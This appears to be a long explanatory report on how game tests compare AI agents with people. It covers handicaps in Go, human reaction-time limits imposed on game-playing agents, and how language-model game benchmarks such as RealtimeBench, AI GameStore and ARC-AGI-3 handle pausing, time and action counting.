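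The engine's own estimates can also overstate a human's chances. 信報 put Shin's chance of winning at 99% when the third game began, but professionals start their games against FineArt with about the same advantage and lose 90% of them. A Go engine calculates its percentage as if both sides will play like the engine from then on, so the 99% did not measure a human player's chance of winning.

Shin's result is consistent with two stones and the extra time having made the two sides roughly equal, since equally strong opponents split three games 2–1 three-quarters of the time. Three games are too few to confirm it, though. In even matches about ten years earlier, Lee Sedol won one game out of five, and the Chinese champion Ke Jie lost all three of his games in 2017.

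Shin would like to try again from a worse position, according to 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026). Morse says the sponsors plan a match every year and may next time keep the two stones but turn on the handicap mode and let KataGo think during its opponent's turn. If Shin then lost, it would be unclear which of the two changes was responsible. Making one change per match would take longer but would show the effect of each.

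## Tests that limit the machine's reactions and precision

In Go, organisers can weaken a machine by giving its opponent extra stones or more time. In a fast video game, they can also make the machine react later, aim less accurately or, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar, act less often. To choose sensible limits, they need to know how quickly, accurately and often people can act.

### Human reactions and aim

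Psychologists measure simple reaction time by asking people to make one fixed response to one kind of signal. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) had 1,469 adults in New Zealand press a mouse button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The average was 231 milliseconds (ms), including about 18 ms of delay from the monitor and mouse. Age made little difference, with averages of 218 ms for people aged 18 to 24 and 239 ms for people aged 59 to 65.

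Other large studies report averages from 233 ms to nearly 400 ms, partly because slow equipment and software can add as much as 100 ms. Practice on the test itself doesn't seem to help much, since *The Effects of Repeated Testing, Simulated Malingering, and Traumatic Brain Injury* found no learning effect. Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018), in *At Human Speed*, cite evidence that playing video games can shorten reaction times. They take 250 ms as the average human reaction time and 200 ms as the fastest plausible one.

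Most decisions in a game take longer than a simple reaction, because the player has to choose between several responses. Under Hick's law, reaction time rises by a roughly constant amount each time the number of equally likely options doubles. A delay based on simple reaction time therefore gives the machine an advantage.

Aiming takes time too. Fitts's law gives the time a person needs to move to a target of width W at distance D:

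time = a + b × log₂(2D/W)

where a and b depend on the person and the device. A target half as wide costs as much extra time as one twice as far away, and people who hurry miss more often. A program that sends coordinates straight to the game doesn't face this trade-off.

### Why an average delay is not enough

The simplest way to slow a machine down is to add a fixed delay equal to the human average, but this leaves out the variation in people's reactions. In Woods and colleagues' data, one person's reaction times had a standard deviation of about 40 ms from trial to trial, while people's averages differed by only 27 ms. The variation is also usually lopsided, because distraction can delay a reaction by much more than anything can speed it up.

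Psychologists often describe this pattern with an ex-Gaussian distribution, which adds together a normally distributed part (mean μ, standard deviation σ) and an exponential part (mean τ) that produces the long tail of slow reactions. *Sequential Effects on Reaction Time Distributions* gives its mean and variance:

mean = μ + τ

variance = σ² + τ²

With μ = 200, σ = 25 and τ = 31, the mean is 231 ms and the standard deviation is about 40 ms, as in the New Zealand data. If an attack in a fighting game lands 250 ms after it becomes visible, a machine with a fixed delay of 231 ms can block it every time, but a person whose reaction times follow this distribution would be too slow about 27% of the time.

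Not everyone's reaction times have a longer tail on the slow side. In *Variable rather than extreme slow reaction times distinguish brain states*, 11,291 of the 21,406 people who took a long attention test had a longer tail on the fast side. But their reaction times still varied, and a fixed delay doesn't reproduce that variation.

A delay also doesn't limit how often a machine acts. A machine that picks a new action every second frame makes 1,800 choices a minute, far more than StarCraft professionals average, no matter how late each one takes effect.

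*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) describes agents with a fuller set of limits that play Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft game. Each agent has an average thinking delay of 80 to 110 ms and an average movement delay of 60 to 80 ms, then needs an average of 120 to 150 ms to recover before it can act again. All three times vary randomly around the agent's own averages. A button press lasts at least 80 ms, and the agent can't detect small changes in speed or tilt. The paper reports preliminary evidence that these agents play more like people than agents without these limits do.

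All of these limits make a machine worse, but people can compensate for their slow reactions by anticipating what will happen next. *Visual attention prediction improves performance of autonomous drone racing agents* cites evidence that drone pilots look where they are going to fly before they move the controls. A machine that has a human delay but can't anticipate may therefore play much worse than a person with the same reaction time.

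### Super Smash Bros. with a delay

Firoiu and colleagues showed how much prediction matters in Super Smash Bros. Melee, a fast fighting game from 2001. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) described an earlier agent that outplayed professionals while reacting in two frames (33 ms). Agents trained with a delay of two or four frames were still fairly strong, but performance fell sharply at around six to ten frames (100 to 167 ms), which is still faster than a person can react.

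In the 2018 experiments, the agent's actions went into a queue, and each took effect a fixed number of steps after the agent chose it. The researchers first tried this on six Atari games with delays of up to 333 ms. Longer delays clearly lowered scores on five of the games, but results on Ms. Pac-Man were mixed.

A delayed agent has to choose each action before it can observe the game state in which that action will take effect. It can see the queue of actions waiting to take effect, but that gives it far more situations to learn. With 18 possible actions and a delay of five steps, there are 18⁵, or about 1.9 million, possible queues for every state of the game.

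Firoiu and colleagues' solution was a neural network that predicts the game's next state from the current state and the next queued action. The agent runs the network once for each queued action, then chooses a new action based on the final predicted state. The researchers tested three agents against Professor Pro, who was then ranked first in the UK and 41st in the world.

| Delay | Predicts the game state | Training | Wins | Losses |
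|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | no | 7 days | 0 | 6 |
| 200 ms | yes | 3 days | 3 | 5 |
| 233 ms | yes | 10 days | 2 | 5 |

These are too few games to show that prediction helped, since six straight losses are compatible with a true win rate of up to 39%. In games between delayed agents, which are better evidence, the agent that predicted all the way through its queue beat the others by a wide margin.

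The matches do suggest that the earlier agent owed much of its superiority to its reflexes. Even with the fastest reactions a person could plausibly have, the new agents lost more games than they won. The researchers couldn't test a delay of 300 ms against people, because the program could no longer make all the necessary predictions in real time.

### Capture the Flag

Human-like delays did much less harm to DeepMind's agents for Quake III Arena Capture the Flag, a first-person game in which two teams try to steal each other's flags and players can "tag" opponents to send them back to their base. Each game lasted five minutes, usually on a new, randomly generated map. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) mixed the agents with 40 people who had experience of such games.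 The agents won more often than the people but had some mechanical advantages.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from seeing an opponent to trying to tag them | 258 ms | 559 ms |
| Tagging accuracy | 80% | 48% |
| Share of tags made at long range | 0.5% | 17% |

People did better at long range, probably because they had a sharper picture and finer control. The agents saw only 84 by 84 pixels and could turn only by a few fixed amounts.

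To see how much the agents depended on speed and accuracy, Jaderberg and colleagues impaired them without retraining and had them play against the game's built-in bots. Slowing their average response time to 375 ms did not change how often they won, but at 448 ms their win rate dropped to 85%. With accuracy lowered to about the human level, they still won more often than people did, although their average margin in flags was about the same. The bots were only moderately strong, so this test may understate how much an impairment would matter against a good player.

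A year later, DeepMind trained new agents with a built-in delay of 267 ms. In *Capture the Flag*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) report that intermediate players won 12% of their games against these agents and strong players won 21%. Testers looking for weaknesses won 30%. If the delay added to the original agents' 258 ms, the new agents would have taken about 525 ms to respond to an opponent, close to the human 559 ms. The delayed agents also tagged opponents about as often as people did, so their advantage must have come largely from other parts of the game.

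These results still don't show that the agents could beat the best human players. In the 2018 tournament, "strong" players were the top eight of the 40 participants, and they had played only a few games of this version.

Human players could also beat the original agents by planning well. DeepMind asked two professional games testers to play as a team on one complicated map that never changed. After six hours, they won consistently. They had worked out the agents' usual routes, drawn maps, and told each other how to avoid them. When the map changed each time, the testers won only 25% of games. The agents' reflexes were the same in both tests, so superior reflexes were not enough to guarantee a win.

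### Solo laps and races in Gran Turismo

Delays may also matter less when the player can plan far ahead, as on a racetrack. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes races between Sony AI's Sophy and some of the world's best players of Gran Turismo, a realistic racing game. Sophy makes only ten decisions a second, but it responds to events in 23 to 30 ms. In Nature's *Peer Review File* for the paper, one referee pointed out that a low decision rate isn't the same as a slow reaction and asked how Sophy would perform with a delay of 250 ms.

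The researchers retrained Sophy with delays of 100, 200 and 250 ms and timed each version driving alone on the Maggiore track. All three beat the best human lap. The test was fairly demanding because Maggiore was the track where people came closest to the original Sophy. In an earlier time trial there, the champion Valerio Gallo lapped in 114.466 seconds and lost to Sophy's 114.249. He later improved to 114.181 after studying Sophy's driving.

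A car travelling at 200 km/h covers about 14 metres in 250 ms. On an empty track nothing unexpected happens in that distance, so the agent, which knows the course, can learn to start each turn a little earlier. Other drivers are harder to predict, and Sophy raced them only without an added delay. In those races, a team of four human drivers beat four copies of Sophy 86–70 in July 2021, then lost to an improved version 104–52 in October.

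Wurman and colleagues replied to the referee that reaction time matters less in racing than in "twitch games", and that people had their own advantage because they could adjust the steering and pedals smoothly, 60 times a second. The solo laps support the first point, but only for solo driving. The second point is hard to assess because the researchers found no substantial gain when they let Sophy act more than ten times a second.

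### A real drone against three champions

Nobody can pause or speed up a contest that involves a physical machine, but the two sides may still sense and react differently. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) raced Swift, a self-flying drone, against three human champions. The pilots stood beside the track wearing video headsets and had a week to practise. All the drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion.

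| Opponent | Swift's wins | Swift's losses |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 5 | 4 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 4 | 3 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 6 | 3 |

Swift won 15 of the 25 races. An evenly matched drone would do at least that well about 21% of the time, so the races are good evidence that Swift had reached the champions' level but weak evidence that it was better. Eight of its ten losses involved a crash, and in the other two it was slower than its opponent. It also set the fastest race time, by half a second.

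Swift took about 40 ms to respond, compared with an average of 220 ms for expert pilots. It also had a sensor that measured its acceleration, which a pilot on the ground can't feel. The pilots had better video, at 120 frames a second to Swift's 30.

Swift took off 120 ms before the human pilots on average, which is about a quarter of its half-second lead in the fastest race. It also flew tighter turns, perhaps because it had learned to plan further ahead than people do. To find out how much its faster reactions helped in the rest of the race, the researchers would have needed to test it with an added reaction delay, as Sony AI did with Sophy.

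### Equal conditions or a test of strategy

Researchers might limit a machine's reactions and precision so that neither side has a mechanical advantage. To isolate strategy, they might instead set stricter limits that make the machine mechanically worse than its opponent, so that it can win only by making better decisions.

If a person reacts in time to 73% of attacks that land after 250 ms, a test under equal conditions should vary the machine's delays in the same way as the person's, so that the machine also blocks about 73% of these attacks on sight. To isolate strategy, a researcher could instead fix the delay at 300 ms. The machine could then block these attacks only by predicting when they were coming.

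If the machine wins with the 300 ms delay and with limits on its accuracy and rate of action, its mechanical skill can't explain the result. But if it loses, we learn little about its strategy, because the handicap may have outweighed better decisions. A loss is more informative when the limits are generous to the machine. Firoiu and colleagues chose delays at the fast end of the human range, so unusually slow reactions can't explain their agents' losses.

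Sophy was so fast that it could often take the lead and stay there without much skill at overtaking. J. Christian Gerdes, another referee whose report Nature published, suggested isolating tactics differently, by racing earlier versions of it whose lap times matched the human drivers'. This would equalise overall speed without measuring reactions, although one side might still be quicker in particular corners.

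### Whether speed is part of the skill

Madan (2020), in *Considerations for Comparing Video Game AI Agents with Humans*, argues that ordinary human play is the wrong baseline for a machine in a real-time game. Computers react faster and more precisely than people, as expected, and this advantage makes it difficult to tell whether they also find better strategies, which is the more interesting question.

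Madan proposes helping the human instead of limiting the machine. In tool-assisted play, a person slows the game down and times each button press to the exact frame. On the Atari game Seaquest, DeepMind's tester averaged 20,182 points and the human record was 276,510, but tool-assisted players have reached the maximum of 999,999.

That gap probably reflects more than better timing, because tool-assisted players can usually also replay a section until it goes perfectly, which a learning agent can't do in a test. A fairer baseline would let people slow the game down but not rewind it. They would still have much more time to think, so the comparison wouldn't measure reflexes alone.

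The main objection to Madan's argument, also used to defend AlphaStar's bursts, is that deciding quickly is part of the skill, so a strategy that nobody can carry out in time isn't a good one. Madan's own example of the Rubik's Cube illustrates this. Any scrambled cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but most competitive solvers use a method that averages 55. Another method needs only a little over 40 but requires memorising up to 537 move sequences instead of about 100. For a person racing against the clock, the longer solution is usually the better choice. If competitors could stop the clock to think, they would use different methods, and the contest would test a different skill.

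The objection is stronger for quick decisions than for raw reflexes. In the Capture the Flag tournament, Jaderberg and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in response time between the strong and the average human players, so the strong players' advantage probably came from something else. A machine that wins because it responds in 30 ms has an advantage that even the best people can't acquire through practice. It may still be the better player, and a test without limits can show that it wins more games. Showing that it has better judgement requires limits, because a fast enough machine can win with quite ordinary decisions.

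## Paused, live and accelerated games

Sony's racing agent responded to events within 30 ms, so researchers had to ask whether its speed was fair to human players. With language models, the concern is that they are too slow. GPT-6.1-sol takes about 19 seconds to choose a move, so in a fast game most of its choices are based on a situation that has already passed.

Anyone who tests such a model has to decide what the game does while the model works out its response. On a paused clock, the game stops until the model responds. On a live clock, it continues at normal speed, and on an accelerated clock, it runs faster than normal. Some researchers also slow the game down without stopping it. The same model can look strong or very weak depending on this setting.

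### What a slow response costs

If a game runs at speed factor s and a model takes L seconds to respond, the game advances during that time by

game time lost = s × L

The speed factor s is the number of seconds the game advances for each second a player spends thinking. It is 0 in a paused game, where the player can think without losing any playing time, and 1 in a live game, where each second of thinking uses up a second of play.

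Jev, the fast model that only scores a list of predefined choices, has an average latency of 0.52 seconds. At double speed, the game advances 2 × 0.52 = 1.04 seconds during each response, or about 62 frames if it normally runs at 60 frames a second. With GPT-6.1-sol, the game advances 19 seconds per response when live and 38 at double speed.

The product s × L also limits how often a model can act. A model that starts each decision as soon as it finishes the last makes 1/(s × L) decisions per second of game time. Jev would make about two decisions per second in a live game and just under one at double speed. GPT-6.1-sol would make about six decisions in a two-minute game.

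We can also use the formula to find how slowly a game must run for a model to respond as quickly, in game time, as a person. The average person in the New Zealand reaction test took 231 ms to press a button. The game would have to run at about 1/82 of its normal speed for GPT-6.1-sol to lose only that much game time per response, and at a little under half speed for Jev.

Average latency can be misleading because one slow response at the wrong moment can end a game. MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed, a language model its developer promotes as fast, usually responds in under a second when it plays Mario, but Pan and colleagues found that one response in 20 took more than 13 seconds.

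### RealtimeBench

Pan and colleagues ran the same games on several clocks in their benchmark RealtimeBench, published in October 2026. (Realtime-Bench, with its Token Clock, is a different project.) RealtimeBench has 180 tasks, 30 for each of six types of game: Mario, Snake, Tetris, an obstacle-dodging game called Temple, a flying and shooting game called River, and Bird, in which the player flaps through gaps between pipes. Ten tasks of each type are for the final test, and the other 20 are for developing an agent.

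The models receive a text description of the game and choose from a list of legal actions. Each action continues until the next choice arrives, so Mario keeps running in the same direction in the meantime.

Pan and colleagues distinguish decision latency, which they call response latency, from action age, the time from the observation until the answer takes effect:

action age = application time − observation time

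Action age can be longer than response time because some games accept a new action only at certain moments. The snake, for example, moves once every 667 ms. If a model observes the board just after a move and responds in 330 ms, its action takes effect only at the next move, so the action age is 667 ms. Action age is therefore better to use in the formula for lost game time.

In one recorded game, turning left was safe when the model observed the board, but the model took 824 ms to respond. By then the snake had moved down once more, and the left turn took it into a deadly decoy.

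Each score is the model's furthest progress as a percentage of a fixed target, capped at 100. The targets are 3,200 pixels of distance in Mario, 85 pieces of food in Snake, 260 lines in Tetris, 130,000 points in Temple, 11,000 points in River and 25 pipes in Bird. Pan and colleagues don't explain where the targets come from, and they report no human scores. A score of 50 means halfway to the target, which may be far above or below what a person would manage.

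The table shows average scores across the six game types on four clocks. The lost game time is calculated from each model's average latency on the live clock.

| Clock | Jev: game time lost per response | Jev: score | GPT-6.1-sol: game time lost per response | GPT-6.1-sol: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paused | 0 | 28.3 | 0 | 43.9 |
| Live | 0.52 s | 13.51 | 19.0 s | 1.51 |
| 1.5 times live | 0.78 s | 10.9 | 28.5 s | 1.5 |
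| Twice live | 1.04 s | 6.6 | 37.9 s | 1.5 |

GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev on five of the six games when the games paused, losing only at River. On the live clock it scored almost nothing. In Snake, its scores work out at about 36 pieces of food per game with pauses and one piece in ten games without them. Speeding the game up further made hardly any difference, presumably because the model's responses were already much too late.

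Jev's scores fell more gradually, and on Bird it did about as well live as paused. In that game the model chooses a schedule of flaps that continues until its next response, so the controls offset much of the effect of the delay. Jev would probably have done worse if the benchmark had accepted only one flap at a time.

Fast responses weren't enough for a good score either. StartLux 27B had the best live average of any model, 16.62, and took 0.82 seconds per response. Several models that responded in half that time or less scored below 8.

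A "live" game can also run slower than people normally play it. Pan and colleagues set a separate clock for each game, and their live version of Temple runs at 30% to 70% of the original game's speed. Doubling that gives 60% to 140%. To add a human baseline, researchers would have to slow the game by the same amount for the human players.

The researchers then used the slow model, GPT-6.1-sol, to coach the fast one, Jev. GPT-6.1-sol analyzed the games Jev had lost, tried other moves in paused copies, and wrote short instructions, such as to release Mario's jump button before jumping again. After two rounds, Jev's live score had risen from 13.51 to 24.19, not far below its uncoached score on the paused clock. GPT-6.1-sol did not help during the games. Human players prepare with coaches in much the same way, and the match clock doesn't count the hours of preparation in either case.

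### Two minutes with a new game

AI GameStore has a proper human baseline, which RealtimeBench lacks. For *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) had a language model write simplified versions of 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and the PC games shop Steam, then tested and corrected each one by hand. They see the collection as a first step towards a test of general intelligence.

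The human baseline comes from 106 people recruited online. Each person played ten randomly chosen games for 120 seconds each and never returned to a game, so about ten or eleven people played each one. The baseline is the median score on each game, and it measures what an ordinary adult can do in the first two minutes.

Seven models played the same games for the same 120 seconds of game time. The game paused after every second of play and sent the model a screenshot. The model replied with five lists of key presses, one for each fifth of the next second, and the game then resumed. Models could also keep written notes.

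The best model, GPT-5.2, scored about 8.5% of the human median in early 2026. Ying and colleagues combined scores from the 100 games using a geometric mean, counting any score below 1% as 1% to avoid zeros.

The 1% floor affects the overall mean because every model failed almost completely on 30% to 40% of the games. If a model scores 1% on 35 of 100 games and has an overall geometric mean of 8.5%, its geometric mean on the other 65 must be about 27%. If its real scores on those 35 games were zero, a floor of 0.1% would have lowered the overall mean to about 3.8%. "Less than a tenth of human level" is correct under the chosen rule, but the models typically scored either about a quarter of the human score or close to zero on a given game.

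The models also needed far more wall-clock time than people. Many spent at least 20 minutes, or about ten seconds for each of the 120 responses, on a game that people finished in two minutes. If the game had kept running while the model responded, a model that slow would have made 12 decisions instead of 120.

The pauses gave the models time to think but didn't make their control as good as a person's. A model had to commit to a full second of key presses at once, so it couldn't correct a mistake during that second as a person could. By the last fifth of the second, it was acting on a screenshot at least 0.8 seconds old, more than three times the average human reaction time.

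Ying and colleagues checked whether slow or clumsy control explained the low scores by looking separately at games that need little coordination or timing, such as puzzles and turn-based strategy games. The models' average scores on these games ranged from 5.9% to 8.2%, about the same as on the full set, so control can't be the whole explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 kept trying to pour coloured liquid into tubes that couldn't accept it, long after a person would have learned the rule.

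But the check doesn't show how much the control scheme mattered, because the two sets contain different games. Puzzles need less timing and more planning, and planning was one of the models' worst areas. Poor timing could lower scores in the action games about as much as poor planning lowers them in the puzzles, which would make the averages match. To measure the effect of time, researchers have to test the same games under different time conditions.

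Later results on AI GameStore are much higher. Ying and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness on the ten games they had made public. It scored 12.46%, compared with 5.91% for Opus 4.5 in the standard harness, though with only ten games the difference could be luck. By October, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) reported in *VISTA* that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten the human median on ten AI GameStore games.

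VISTA is a harness that stores every picture the game has produced. Before it acts, the model can look back at any of them, compare several, or enlarge part of one. The human players had two minutes and had to rely on memory. The result shows that a model can now outscore a typical first-time player on these games if it has unlimited time between moves, an impressive change within a year. It doesn't show that the model could do so at the speed people played.

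Han and colleagues also report that their system beat novice human players on GameWorld, a set of 170 tasks in 34 browser games. Earlier in 2026, Ouyang, Hu and colleagues had concluded in *GameWorld* that even the best agent was far from human performance.

Ouyang and colleagues give the standard argument for pausing. A slower model faces a harder situation by the time it acts, so a live score mixes the quality of its decisions with the speed of its hardware and internet connection. Pausing removes the effect of speed. This is a good reason to pause when comparing models with each other, but a weaker one when comparing them with people, because only the human players then have a time limit. The researchers also built an unpaused version, GameWorld-RT, to study the effect of delay.

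### The same game at five speeds

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) ran the cleanest experiment of this kind in *GYM-ANYTHING-RT*. They had coding agents write 100 small games that require quick reactions. In one, the player must enter a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. Each game can run at normal speed, slowed down, or paused, without changing anything else about the task.

The strongest model Aggarwal and Welleck tested, GPT-6 Astra at a very high reasoning setting, solved 9% of the games at normal speed and 75% when the games paused. They note that agents often need more than ten seconds per action, so the second column applies the formula above to a ten-second response.

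| Game speed | Game time lost in ten seconds | Games solved |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 s | 9% |
| 1/4 | 2.5 s | 17% |
| 1/16 | 0.63 s | 48% |
| 1/64 | 0.16 s | 57% |
| Paused | 0 | 75% |

Since the games were the same, most of Astra's failures at normal speed must have come from being slow. More reasoning helped only when there was time for it. At a low reasoning setting, Astra solved 8% at normal speed, almost the same as with more reasoning, but only 58% when the games paused.

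The gap between the last two rows is harder to explain. At 1/64 speed, a ten-second response takes 0.16 seconds of game time, which is faster than an average person can press a button, yet Astra scored only 57%, compared with 75% when the game paused. Some of its responses may have taken much longer than ten seconds. Another likely reason is that a paused game returned three to six frames in order, which show directly how things are moving, while a moving game returned one screenshot at a time.

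For a human baseline, one of the authors played 20 of the games at normal speed, seeing each for the first time. The author solved nine (45%) in an average of 2.2 minutes each. Astra took 7.2 minutes per attempt. The baseline is very rough because it comes from one person and 20 games (the 95% interval runs from about 23% to 68%), and someone who helped design the benchmark is not a typical player.

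The comparison depends heavily on whether the game pauses. At normal speed, the human solved five times as many games as Astra. With pauses, Astra solved far more than the human, who had none. Nobody measured what share of games a person could solve if the keyboard stopped moving whenever they wanted to think, but it is probably well above 45%.

Astra also did better without pauses when the researchers let it write and run programs. Its success rate at normal speed rose from 9% to 31%. For the moving keyboard, it wrote a script that found the right key in the picture and clicked it within 200 ms. The model still decided what to do, but the much faster script located and clicked the keys. Whether that should count depends on the purpose of the comparison. A player who used such a script in a gaming tournament would be disqualified, but the script is a good solution for someone who just wants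 the task done.

### How different benchmarks treat time

In *ROAR*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal in a shooting game where up to four players collect coins or fight each other. In the turn-based version, the game waits for all players to choose. In the real-time versions, it advances every 250 ms or 40 ms, and a character stands still if its model hasn't answered.

Gemini-3.1 Pro had a typical latency of 3.2 seconds, so with 40 ms steps its character did something on about one step in 81. Its average score over four types of match fell from about 0.85 to 0.34. (The paper prints the first figure as 0.87, but the four scores behind it average 0.845.)

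The solo matches are the easiest to interpret because no opponent's delay affects the score. Gemini scored 0.93 when the game paused for its response and 0.22 with 250 ms steps. Qwen-3.5 27B, a smaller model with a latency of 0.21 seconds, dropped only from 0.36 to 0.31, so it outscored Gemini with 250 ms steps. A simple scripted bot scored 0.37 at every speed and beat both models in real time.

ROAR and RealtimeBench are both described as real-time, but the same 3.2 seconds of thinking can set a player back much more in ROAR. In RealtimeBench, Mario can make progress while the model thinks if he is already running in the right direction. A ROAR character performs an action for a single step and then stops.

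VideoGameBench, an earlier benchmark from 2025, has models play commercial games from the 1990s from the screen alone. The games run in real time, although a "Lite" version pauses them. It measures progress by checkpoints taken from people's walkthrough videos, so it has a human route through each game but no scores from a group of players to compare with. Real-Time Reasoning Gym, also earlier, has three simpler games. Its clock can advance with tokens, as in Realtime-Bench, or with actual time.

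| Benchmark | What the game does while the model thinks | What its scores are compared with |
|---|---|---|
| RealtimeBench | pauses, runs live, or runs 1.5 or 2 times faster | fixed targets of unexplained origin |
| AI GameStore | pauses after every second of play | median of 106 people's scores, playing without pauses |
| GameWorld | pauses; runs on in a separate version | novice human players |
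| Gym-Anything-RT | pauses, runs slowly, or runs live | one author on 20 games, playing live |
| ROAR | waits for all players, or moves on every 250 or 40 ms | a scripted bot and random play |
| VideoGameBench | runs live; pauses in the "Lite" version | checkpoints from human walkthroughs |
| Real-Time Reasoning Gym | advances with tokens or with actual time | other models |

The benchmarks that control timing best tend to have the weakest human baselines. RealtimeBench can show precisely how a model's score changes with speed, but not whether any of the scores are good by human standards. AI GameStore can compare a model with a reasonable sample of people, but the model and the people play under different time conditions.

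If a model loses to people even when the game pauses while it chooses a move, as all seven models did on AI GameStore in early 2026, lack of time can't explain the loss. A win in a paused game is much harder to interpret, because extra time may have made up for worse play. Shin Jinseo's two-stone win over KataGo is hard to interpret for the same reason.

The game could also be paused for people. This would make little difference in most puzzles, since nothing happens while the player thinks. It could help a great deal in action games, just as slow-motion play raises human scores on Atari. None of the human players in AI GameStore or Gym-Anything-RT had that option, so we don't know how much pausing would help people compared with the models.

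### One Pokémon run, three verdicts

The early Pokémon games seem to avoid this problem because they are mostly turn-based. In a battle, the game waits indefinitely for the player to choose an attack, so a slow model loses nothing by taking longer to think. From 2025, several developers broadcast language models playing these games for weeks.

Pausing the game makes it unclear how long a run took. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue after about 813 hours, then again in about 406 hours with an improved harness. People usually need about 25 to 30 hours. On another stream, OpenAI's o3 finished the nearly identical Pokémon Red in 18,184 steps, and GPT-5 did it in 6,470. GPT-5 needed about a third as many steps as o3, but we can't rank it against Gemini from these figures because one developer counted hours and the other counted steps.

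A hypothetical run shows how far the measures can diverge. Suppose a model finishes a game in 6,500 steps. At each step it thinks for 60 seconds, and the game then runs for eight seconds while the character walks or fights. A typical person takes 26 hours to finish the same game.

| Measure | The model's total | Compared with a person's 26 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | 123 hours | nearly five times slower |
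| In-game time, paused while the model thinks | 14 hours | almost twice as fast |
| In-game time, running while the model thinks | 123 hours | nearly five times slower |
| Steps | 6,500 | no comparison without counting the person's steps |

All four rows describe the same play. Wall-clock time mostly measures how fast the model's hardware is. If the model responded twice as fast, the run would take 69 hours with the same moves.

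In-game time here depends on whether the developer stopped the emulator between steps, even though the game itself records it. The timer in Pokémon Red and Blue also stops at 255 hours and 59 minutes. If Gemini's emulator had kept running throughout, both of its runs would have ended showing that time, although one took twice as long.

Developers often prefer to count steps because steps don't depend on the hardware or the emulator. But the harness defines what a step is. In one harness, a step may be a single button press, while in another the model can choose a distant door and a route-finding program will press all the buttons needed to get there. If the second harness replaces ten presses with one step on average, the same journey looks ten times as efficient. A person's playthrough can also be counted in steps, but someone must first choose which of these units to use.

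## Counting actions instead of time

A step count for Pokémon depends on the harness, because one step may be a button press in one harness and a walk across town in another. ARC-AGI-3 avoids this problem by having the game define what counts as one action. The ARC Prize Foundation released this set of 135 small puzzle games in March 2026 to test how AI agents cope with unfamiliar situations. An agent's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people playing the same game for the first time, not on how long it takes.

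### Games that wait for the player

Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Players have at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nobody tells them the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation says it made its games turn-based to test reasoning rather than perception. Nothing on the grid changes until the player acts, so a model that takes 19 seconds per response is at no disadvantage. Only inputs that affect the game count as actions, so models can reason and use internal tools without adding to their action count.

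The foundation considered several things that an intelligent player might save, including data, time, computing power and risk, and used the action count to represent all of them. The count works fairly well for data and risk, because a player who acts less sees less of the game and has fewer chances to lose. It works badly for time and computing power, because an agent can save actions by thinking for hours. Han and colleagues report that official runs have a 12-hour limit, while the human testers had to stop after 30 minutes. GPT-6 Astra's best run in the standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 per game if it played each of the 55 test games once, while the human testers received about $14 per game.

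Human testers also had little reason to limit their actions. They earned a bonus for each game they finished in a limited session, and pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker than working it out. The baseline is therefore probably higher than the number of actions people would need if they were paid to use fewer.

### About ten newcomers per game

To set the baseline, ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public (458 in its later account) on 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. Each session lasted 90 minutes and paid $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game finished. People played about nine games in a session and had one attempt at each. They could restart the current level but not return to earlier ones. Staff asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game and stopped them at 30.

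ARC Prize aimed to have ten people try each game and kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The final 135 games are about a third of the 414 candidates, although some candidates may have been revised versions of others, since designers reworked games that failed.

Some of the rules make the human success rate look higher than it was. A session of 30 actions or fewer didn't count as an attempt, and ARC Prize excluded people who rushed from game to game without much effort. On the other hand, the median failed attempt lasted only 5.9 minutes, so many people evidently gave up long before the time limit, perhaps to try an easier game for the same $5. They might have succeeded if they had kept trying.

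### From action counts to a score

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent completes it in a actions, then

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

An agent that matches the baseline gets 100%, and one that takes twice as many actions gets 25%. A level that an agent doesn't complete scores zero. Squaring the ratio of baseline actions to agent actions is meant to separate nearly human play from much less efficient play. According to the version history in ARC Prize (2026), the scorer began squaring the ratio on 9 March 2026. Before that, taking twice as many actions earned 50%.

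The equation printed in *ARC-AGI-3* instead caps the ratio h/a at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a level score of 132%. But the accompanying text and ARC Prize's scoring documentation both give a maximum of 115%. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) and *OPINE-World* (2026), two papers about agents for these games, also describe the official scorer as squaring first and capping second. The formula above is therefore the one to use. Under it, an agent reaches the maximum score with about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and using even fewer doesn't raise the score.

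A game's score is then the average of its level scores, with each level weighted by its number. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so the first level counts for about 5% of the score and the last for 29%. This limits the reward for luck on the first level, which is meant to be easy. For example, random play completes the first level of the game ls20 about once in 355 tries.

A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. An agent that completes only the first five of six levels gets at most 15/21, or 71%, however few actions it uses. The final score is the average over all the games.

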